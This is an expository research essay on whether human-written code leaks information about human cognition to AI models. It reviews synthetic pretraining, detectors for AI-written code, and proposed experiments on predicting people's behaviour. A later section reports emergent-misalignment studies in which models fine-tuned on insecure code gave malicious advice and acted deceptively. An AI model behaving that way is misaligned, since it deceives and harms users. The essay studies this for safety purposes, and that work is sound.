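Neither network trained on natural data, but natural data affected the settings. For each size of model, Cowsik and colleagues chose the learning rates, the batch size and the strength of the penalty by checking the loss on web text and human DNA. These choices can pass on only a little information. If they had tried eight values for each of four settings, choosing one of the 4,096 combinations would convey at most 12 bits. They also picked the reward after trying several at small scale, and choosing among 16 rewards would add at most 4 bits. A total of 16 bits is far too little to describe how people think, though the choices could favour training data that happen to resemble human text.

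The ten shortcuts are a larger influence. Each replaces a pattern that is common in Brainf*ck programs written by people, such as clearing a cell. Written out in full, they come to about 70 characters from a set of eight, or roughly 200 bits. Their effect on the search can be large, as a program that prints 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on illustrates:

```
+[.L>]
```

The shortcut `L` triples a value and moves it one cell to the right. Without shortcuts, the same program is longer:

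```
+[.[->+++<]>]
```

Unguided sampling writes the first version about once in 900 million attempts, and would write the second about once in 23 trillion if the language had no shortcuts. So powers of three are much easier to find partly because somebody gave tripling its own symbol. The unguided programs in the table could use the same shortcuts, so the shortcuts don't explain the advantage of self-play.

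The language was also designed by a person. Its loops have one entry and one exit, so every program has a treewidth of at most 2, as explained in the section on control flow. A collection of these programs would contain that evidence about the designer, but the learner trains only on their outputs. The outputs may reflect some of the structure, since nested loops tend to print patterns within patterns. They can't reveal how people divide up a program, because the language has no functions, modules or names.

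All of these influences are in a specification that one person could read: a small machine, a reward, some settings and the training software. The earlier limit on what a search can reveal applies here too. Someone could make the specification cleaner by removing the shortcuts and choosing the settings by how well the learner predicts a different universal machine's outputs. This would probably take more computing, because the shortcuts seemed to make self-play more efficient in early tests.

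Information about people could still reach the model after training. When Cowsik and colleagues put examples in their model's input, it learned to reverse strings and look up paired values with nearly 100% accuracy, without any change to its weights. A much more capable model of this kind might infer programmers' habits from code it was asked to repair. Its users would have to keep human-written code out of its input too.

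### What such a model lacks for engineering

The learner predicts bytes, and its training data includes no programs or descriptions of what a program should do. The generator is trained to write programs that help the learner learn, not to solve problems. Neither model has information about the strength of steel, the instructions of a particular processor or the layout of a common file format. Cowsik and colleagues call such facts contingent information and say that a model must get them from the world. They do not present self-play as a replacement for natural data.

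A model can learn how code behaves without human examples if it is trained on the programs as well as their results. In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on randomly generated, meaningless programs in a simple language called MicroPy, along with each step of their execution. The model then correctly ran human-written programs, including ones for binary multiplication and for solving logic problems.

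However, running a program is much easier than designing one, and this approach brings back some of the structure that self-play leaves out. MicroPy programs contain procedures, which are much like functions, and whoever sets up the random generator has to decide how long they tend to be. Random programs are also a poor contrast set for function size, because their procedure boundaries depend on the generator's settings and there is no task for which a human programmer could write a matching program.

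### Warm-ups before human text

Because generated data contain so few facts, most researchers use them only to prepare a model for human text or code. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) used grids of 12 by 12 cells, each in one of ten states. At every step, a small random neural network sets each cell's new state from its current state and those of its neighbours. To remove the most repetitive sequences, the researchers discarded any that a standard compression program could shrink to less than half its size.

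A model with 3 billion parameters was first trained on 164 million tokens of this data, then on 98 billion tokens of educational web text. Its perplexity, the number of equally likely options that would leave it just as uncertain, was about 6% lower than that of a model trained without this warm-up. The model without the warm-up needed 1.6 times as many tokens to reach the same result that the warmed-up model reached earlier in training. Warm-ups also helped with code, where simpler patterns worked best. Choosing patterns to suit human code is a small human influence.

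Even simpler generators can help. In *Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026), models first trained on the output of short programs that print balanced brackets, sort symbols or remove duplicates. In one test, which required finding a value among 30 labelled ones, this warm-up with brackets raised accuracy from about 10% to 98%. Shuffling the data within each warm-up sequence removed the benefits, so they depend on the patterns and not just on extra training. After a warm-up of a few million tokens, models needed only 55% of the usual web text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics to match the results of standard training.

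*Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues, 2026) reports less consistent benefits. Cellular automata, grammars and piano music all helped small models predict English, Dutch and Chinese, but did not reliably improve scores on language tests. A warm-up on English Wikipedia worked much better. Lee and colleagues, however, found that cellular automata worked better than ten times as much human text, so the result may depend on the size of the model or the kind of automaton. Some of Veitsman and colleagues' data also came from people, since they took their grammar rules from a collection of analysed English sentences and used music that people had composed and played.

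In PRECOCIAL, human influence enters during the design of the generator. Gu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 repeatedly rewrite a program that generates training data. In each round after the first, they showed the model 300 bytes of human text or code, and they kept a new version only if it helped a network learn that kind of data. They rejected any generator that printed English words, but this filter could not remove the information about the structure of human writing that the search had already absorbed. The warm-up improved results on three of the four datasets and made no difference on the fourth, a collection of Python code.

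The traces return once training on human code begins, and using less of that code barely weakens them. In the earlier example with 30,000 authors, using only 67% of them raises the error in the average function length from about 0.04 lines to about 0.05. A warm-up would be more useful before training on code that someone has collected and cleaned. If the saving were similar there, that person would have a third less code to check, but these studies did not test this.

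## Testing what a model could still learn about people

Someone who has cleaned a corpus, or replaced it, needs a way to check the result. It helps to keep three questions apart:

- Can a classifier tell the cleaned human code from code that a machine made?
- Does the difference between them contain information about how people think?
- Would an AI trained on the code use that information to model people?

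Cleaned code could be easy to recognise as human-written and still teach an AI nothing about human minds. It could also contain a lot of information about minds that a particular AI never uses.

### A classifier test

*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) describes a general method for checking whether two collections differ. For code, the steps would be:

1. Take equal numbers of human and machine-made files and label each with its origin.
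2. Shuffle them and set some aside for testing.
3. Train a classifier on the rest to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test files.
5. Work out how likely that accuracy would be if the two collections were alike.

If the collections are alike, the classifier can only guess. According to *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022), the accuracy of guessing over n test files has a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/(4n). Its standard deviation is therefore 1/(2√n), or about 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 files. With 1,000 files, 60% would be more than six standard deviations above chance, but 51% could easily be luck. With about 10,000 files, 51% would be two standard deviations above chance.

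The two collections should contain programs for the same tasks, in the same language, compiled in the same way and of similar total size. Individual functions should not be matched for length, since that would hide any difference in how people and machines divide a program. All the files from one project should go on the same side of the split between training and test data, or the classifier may learn to recognise projects. Superoptimised fragments provide good matches for a few dozen instructions, but nobody has a comparable set of whole programs yet.

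### From accuracy to bits

A file can reveal at most one bit about its origin, because there are only two equally likely answers. If a classifier has accuracy a, the files reveal on average at least

1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

bits each. The true figure may be higher, because a better classifier might use clues that this one missed.

| Accuracy on one file | Bits per file, at least | Independent files needed for a majority vote that is right about 98% of the time |
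|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.0003 | 10,500 |
| 55% | 0.007 | 420 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 101 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 13 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 3 to 5 |

Suppose the classifier classifies 60% of files correctly, and someone has 101 independent files that all have the same origin. On average it will get about 61 of them right, with a standard deviation of about 5. The majority will be wrong only if it gets 50 or fewer right, which happens about 2% of the time. A residue of 0.03 bits per program is therefore enough to identify the origin of a corpus, even though it says little about any single program.

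A vote doesn't account for how confident the classifier is. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) notes that multiplying a classifier's odds by a known constant gives the likelihood ratio. The constant is 1 when there are equal numbers of human and machine-made files, so a file that a well-calibrated classifier rates as 60% likely to be human has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If 61 files have this ratio and the other 40 have its inverse, the combined ratio is 1.5²¹, or about 5,000.

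Both calculations assume that files are independent, but files from one project share authors, tools and copied code. If the classifier's results on any two files have a correlation of 0.1, then 101 files provide only about as much information as nine independent ones, and the vote is right about 73% of the time. No number of such files can provide more information than ten independent ones. This limit largely doesn't apply to a corpus drawn from thousands of unrelated projects.

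These bits measure only information about the code's origin. If one tool writes a particular byte at the start of every file, that byte could provide a full bit of information about origin even if it provided none about human memory.

### Differences that have nothing to do with minds

Classifiers can be very good at recognising code written by AI models. Nirob, Ehsan and Rahman (2026), in *Whitespaces Don't Lie*, used simple measurements of style and structure on 600,000 human and AI samples. Given one random sample of each kind, their classifier would rate the AI sample as more likely to be AI-written about 99.5% of the time.

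Some of the clues are trivial. *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026), an entry in a contest for detecting AI-written code, reports that AI samples often began with a line containing only the name of the programming language, which is left over from the way chatbots format their answers. The source file names that inflated the results on identifying programmers from binaries were a similar false clue.

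Different AI models also write code differently. For *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025) had 20 AI models write programs for the same 250 tasks, ten times each. Their classifier named the right model 88.5% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. Accuracy stayed high in tests on altered programs, at 91% without comments and formatting and 93% with shortened names. If AI models are this easy to tell apart, a classifier that separates human code from one model's code may have learned only that model's habits.

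A better test would be to train the classifier on human code and code from several unrelated machine sources, then test it on a machine source it has never seen. It could then no longer rely on the habits of one generator. Any remaining difference between human and machine code could come from something other than human thinking, such as years of maintenance that the machine-made programs never had.

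A detector can also fail to recognize human code that still contains signs of its origin. Djire (2026), in *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life*, tested three existing detectors and eight general AI models on solutions to 18 programming problems. Two of the detectors labelled almost every program AI-written and scored exactly 50%, the same as guessing. Gemini 3 Flash classified only 8% of one set of 36 programs correctly. Reversing its answers would give 92%, so the programs did contain information about their origin. Someone testing a cleaned corpus should therefore train a new classifier on that corpus and report its accuracy on human and machine-made files separately.

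The tester can find where a difference lies by removing one feature from both collections and retraining the classifier. Suppose accuracy falls from 70% to 55% when a tool moves all the function boundaries at random. The information the classifier finds drops from about 0.12 bits per file to 0.007, so most of it depended on the boundaries. This doesn't show that the boundaries contain information about memory, because they can have other causes.

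### Predicting the results of psychology experiments

A more direct test would measure whether the code helps a model learn about people. A researcher could train one model on cleaned human code and another of the same size on synthetic code, then train both on the results of psychology experiments. If the first model needs fewer human responses to reach the same accuracy, the human code probably contained something useful for predicting people.

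No published study appears to have made this comparison with cleaned code. The Centaur study did the reverse, training a model on psychology experiments and then testing its answers about code.

The data for such a test exist. Psych-101, which was used to train Centaur, contains 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) introduces a larger collection, Psych-201, with about 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. Both describe the experiments in ordinary language. A model trained only on code could not read these descriptions, so the researcher would have to translate them into symbols. Memory experiments would be the most relevant. For example, a model could receive a list of numbers and predict which ones a person will forget.

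In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) offer a template for measuring the speed of learning. They trained language models on a sixteenth, an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of Psych-101. Each larger set contained the smaller ones, and every set included all 160 experiments. For a model with 14 billion parameters, successive doublings of the data lowered the loss by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008.

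In their results, eight models of very different sizes had losses within 0.028 of one another on familiar experiments after training on all of Psych-101, but the losses were spread over 0.244 on 18 new experiments. Training on a large amount of psychology data can therefore hide differences between models. The comparison should begin with a few hundred responses and include experiments that neither model has seen.

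Veitsman and colleagues, who trained models on music and other symbols before language, used two measures that would suit this test. The first is the average loss over the whole of training, and the second is the amount of data each model needs to reach the same loss. If the model trained on synthetic code needs 40,000 human responses to reach a certain loss, and the one trained on cleaned human code needs 30,000, the human code has reduced the data needed by 25%.

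### A model of arithmetic that predicts gamblers

A related experiment shows that a saving like this would not be enough by itself. In *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) trained a model with about 10 million parameters on a million made-up equations, such as 0.5 × 100 = 50. They then gave it gambles written as equations and fitted a simple formula to predict which gambles people had chosen from the model's internal activity.

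The table shows how much of the variation in people's choices each method explained, over about 13,000 gambling problems.

| Method | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| The same model without training | 21.0% |
| Choosing by expected value | 31.6% |
| Prospect theory, a standard psychological account | 51.5% |
| Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, given equations | 63.6% |
| Arithmetic model, numbers spread evenly | 69.3% |
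| Arithmetic model, numbers as common as in daily life | 70.8% |

For the last row, Zhu and colleagues matched the frequencies of probabilities to those in English phrases and the frequencies of amounts to those in British bank payments, so the equations contained a little information about people. But training on evenly spread numbers had already provided 48.3 of the 49.8 points gained over the untrained model. The model predicted people well mainly because its task, like theirs, required weighing amounts by probabilities.

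Code contains plenty of arithmetic, so a model trained on cleaned code would probably predict gamblers' choices better than an untrained model, even if the cleaning had been perfect. The synthetic code therefore has to teach the same arithmetic.

Structure in code can also be mistaken for something specifically human. In *Learning Music Helps You Read*, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020) trained networks on various kinds of data, froze everything except the part that represents individual words, and trained that part on Spanish. Perplexity, where lower is better, was 493 after training on random words and 139 after training on Java without comments. Training on artificial sequences of matching brackets lowered it to 171, about 91% of the improvement that Java gave. Nesting the brackets made no difference.

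### Controls

The most useful control is to train the models to predict a simple program as well as people. The program would make choices in the same psychology experiments, always taking the option with the highest expected reward. If human code reduces the data needed to predict people by 25% and the data needed to predict the program by 22%, nearly all of the benefit comes from general ability. A 25% reduction for people and none for the program would be much stronger evidence of a human trace in the code.

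The comparison should also include the original code, before cleaning. If even the original code gives no advantage over synthetic code, the test may be too weak to detect anything, and the same result for cleaned code would be little evidence about what the cleaning did.

| Result | Explanation that does not involve human thinking | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier recognises human code | It has learned one machine's habits | Test it on a new machine source |
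| Accuracy falls to 50% after cleaning | The classifier always gives the same answer | Report accuracy for each origin |
| Training on code helps predict people | The code taught arithmetic or matching brackets | Use synthetic code with the same operations |
| Any earlier training helps | The model starts from more useful settings | Train another model on random symbols |
| A model predicts familiar experiments well | It has learned how often people repeat a choice | Hide the content of each question |
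| Human code helps only with experiments described in words | English remained in messages or names | Describe the experiments in symbols |

Two of these false alarms appeared in related work. Veitsman and colleagues found that even sequences of random numbers modestly improved the prediction of language. In Psych-101, critics had suspected that models ignored the questions and relied on each person's earlier choices. When Oh and Gobet hid the content of the questions and the feedback, their models lost 75.7% of what they had learned and did worse than chance, so earlier choices alone could not explain the results.

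### Facts that nobody wrote down

The psychology test would show that code contains usable information about people. Because the researcher supplies the human responses, it would not show whether an AI would work out that information unprompted. Several experiments show that language models can infer facts not stated in their training data.

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, call this inductive out-of-context reasoning. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and an unnamed one, such as "City 50337". All the known cities were at least 2,000 km away, and no document identified the unnamed city. When asked afterwards to name it, the model was right 56% of the time. It could also often pick out a typical food from there.

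Another of their tasks is closer to learning an average from a corpus. The models trained on individual flips of coins that landed heads 70% or 80% of the time. Telling these coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so a model has to combine many examples. The researchers could identify a model's coin from the probabilities in its answers for 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all eight of GPT-4.

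The models were unreliable on harder tasks, and Treutlein and colleagues doubted that models of that time could do the same in situations that matter for safety. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and both models are now very old.

Emergent misalignment is more worrying because the training data were code. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises the original 2025 experiment, in which Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code that the prompts had not asked for. Some of the models then gave malicious advice or acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to programming. Models trained on secure code did not, nor did models trained on insecure code that the prompts presented as teaching material.

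The teaching examples matter most here because similar code had a different effect when there was an innocent reason for writing it. The models therefore seem to have learned something about the kind of author who would write such code. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites studies that found internal features for different personas and showed that these features help cause the effect. It also describes a case in which training on harmless data about outdated bird classifications unexpectedly changed the identity a model adopted.

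Later work has largely confirmed the effect. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment scores fell in all four families of models it tested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and found that deception rose by 23.1 percentage points, but it notes that other researchers found no effect in Qwen3-32B. According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), further training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour greatly reduced misalignment in ordinary tests, but some remained when the prompt resembled the original coding task. A test of what a model has learned should therefore include prompts that resemble its training data.

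Before they were trained on distances or insecure code, all these models had already been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including text about Paris and about people who deceive others. The experiments therefore show that a model can connect new evidence to things it has already learned about, but not that a model trained only on cleaned code could learn about people from scratch.

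### What filtering has achieved elsewhere

The best evidence that removing data can keep a model ignorant comes from *Deep Ignorance*, a project on bioweapons. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their stricter filter removed the 8.42% of documents in the main stage of training that contained at least two terms from a list.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of the missing material. The filtered models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by earlier methods. But they could still use dangerous information when a prompt contained it.

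O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, their models were not consistently harder to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a general tendency, such as toxicity, doesn't depend on precise facts in the same way. Traces of human memory limits in code resemble precise knowledge in some respects, since a limit on memory is a definite fact, but they appear in more than a small share of files.

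Their work also shows how a test can overstate what a model knows. On the standard multiple-choice questions about bioweapons, always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. Psychology experiments may contain similar shortcuts, and the researcher should look for them before comparing models.

### A pattern with no one to attribute it to

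A sceptic might argue that cleaned code is safe even if it is full of human traces, because a model never exposed to the idea of a designer can't attribute them to anyone. It can learn that functions rarely keep more than about seven variables in use, just as it might learn that one processor instruction is more common than another. Predicting the next token doesn't require an explanation for either pattern.

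*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) gives this argument some support. It distinguishes induction, which finds a common pattern in the training data, from abduction, which explains new data using facts from earlier training. A model with no facts about people could still find patterns in human-written code by induction, but it would have few relevant facts for explaining that code by abduction.

One reply is that a good learner looks for compact explanations, even ones it has no name for. Suppose a single hidden cognitive limit helps predict function length, nesting and forgotten last steps, and so shortens the encoding of each function by a thousandth of a bit. Over a billion functions, that saves a million bits, far more than representing the limit would take. Treutlein and colleagues tested something similar by training models on the outputs of two mathematical functions without naming either.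 The models identified the pair more often than chance, but did poorly overall.

Code also supplies some of the missing ideas. A cache is a small, fast store that has to discard items when it is full, much like working memory. A chess program has to account for an opponent who chooses moves. A capable model could combine these ideas to form the idea of something like a designer with a small memory.

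Even then, the model would not have learned that the designer resembles its users. It might infer this after a few conversations in which people lose track of long lists. Identifying the size of human memory from 16 possibilities takes only 4 bits, and a model could learn that much from its users directly. Learning in detail which mistakes reviewers overlook would take far more evidence, so code that already contained that information would be a greater concern.

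The sceptic's argument is therefore fairly strong for a small model that only predicts code, but much weaker for a capable system that reasons about its own origins or talks to people.

An experiment could help settle whether a model trained on code shaped by a memory limit learns to predict people with that limit more quickly. A researcher could write two program generators, identical except that the first splits any function that needs more than five variables at once and the second allows nine. A separate model would train on each generator's programs, with no human code or text. Both models would then learn to predict the behaviour of simulated people, some of whom can remember five items and others nine. If each model learned faster to predict the people whose limit matched its training programs, the limit hidden in the code would have carried over to predictions of behaviour. If neither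 did, the researcher could repeat the test with larger, more capable models to see whether the effect appears.
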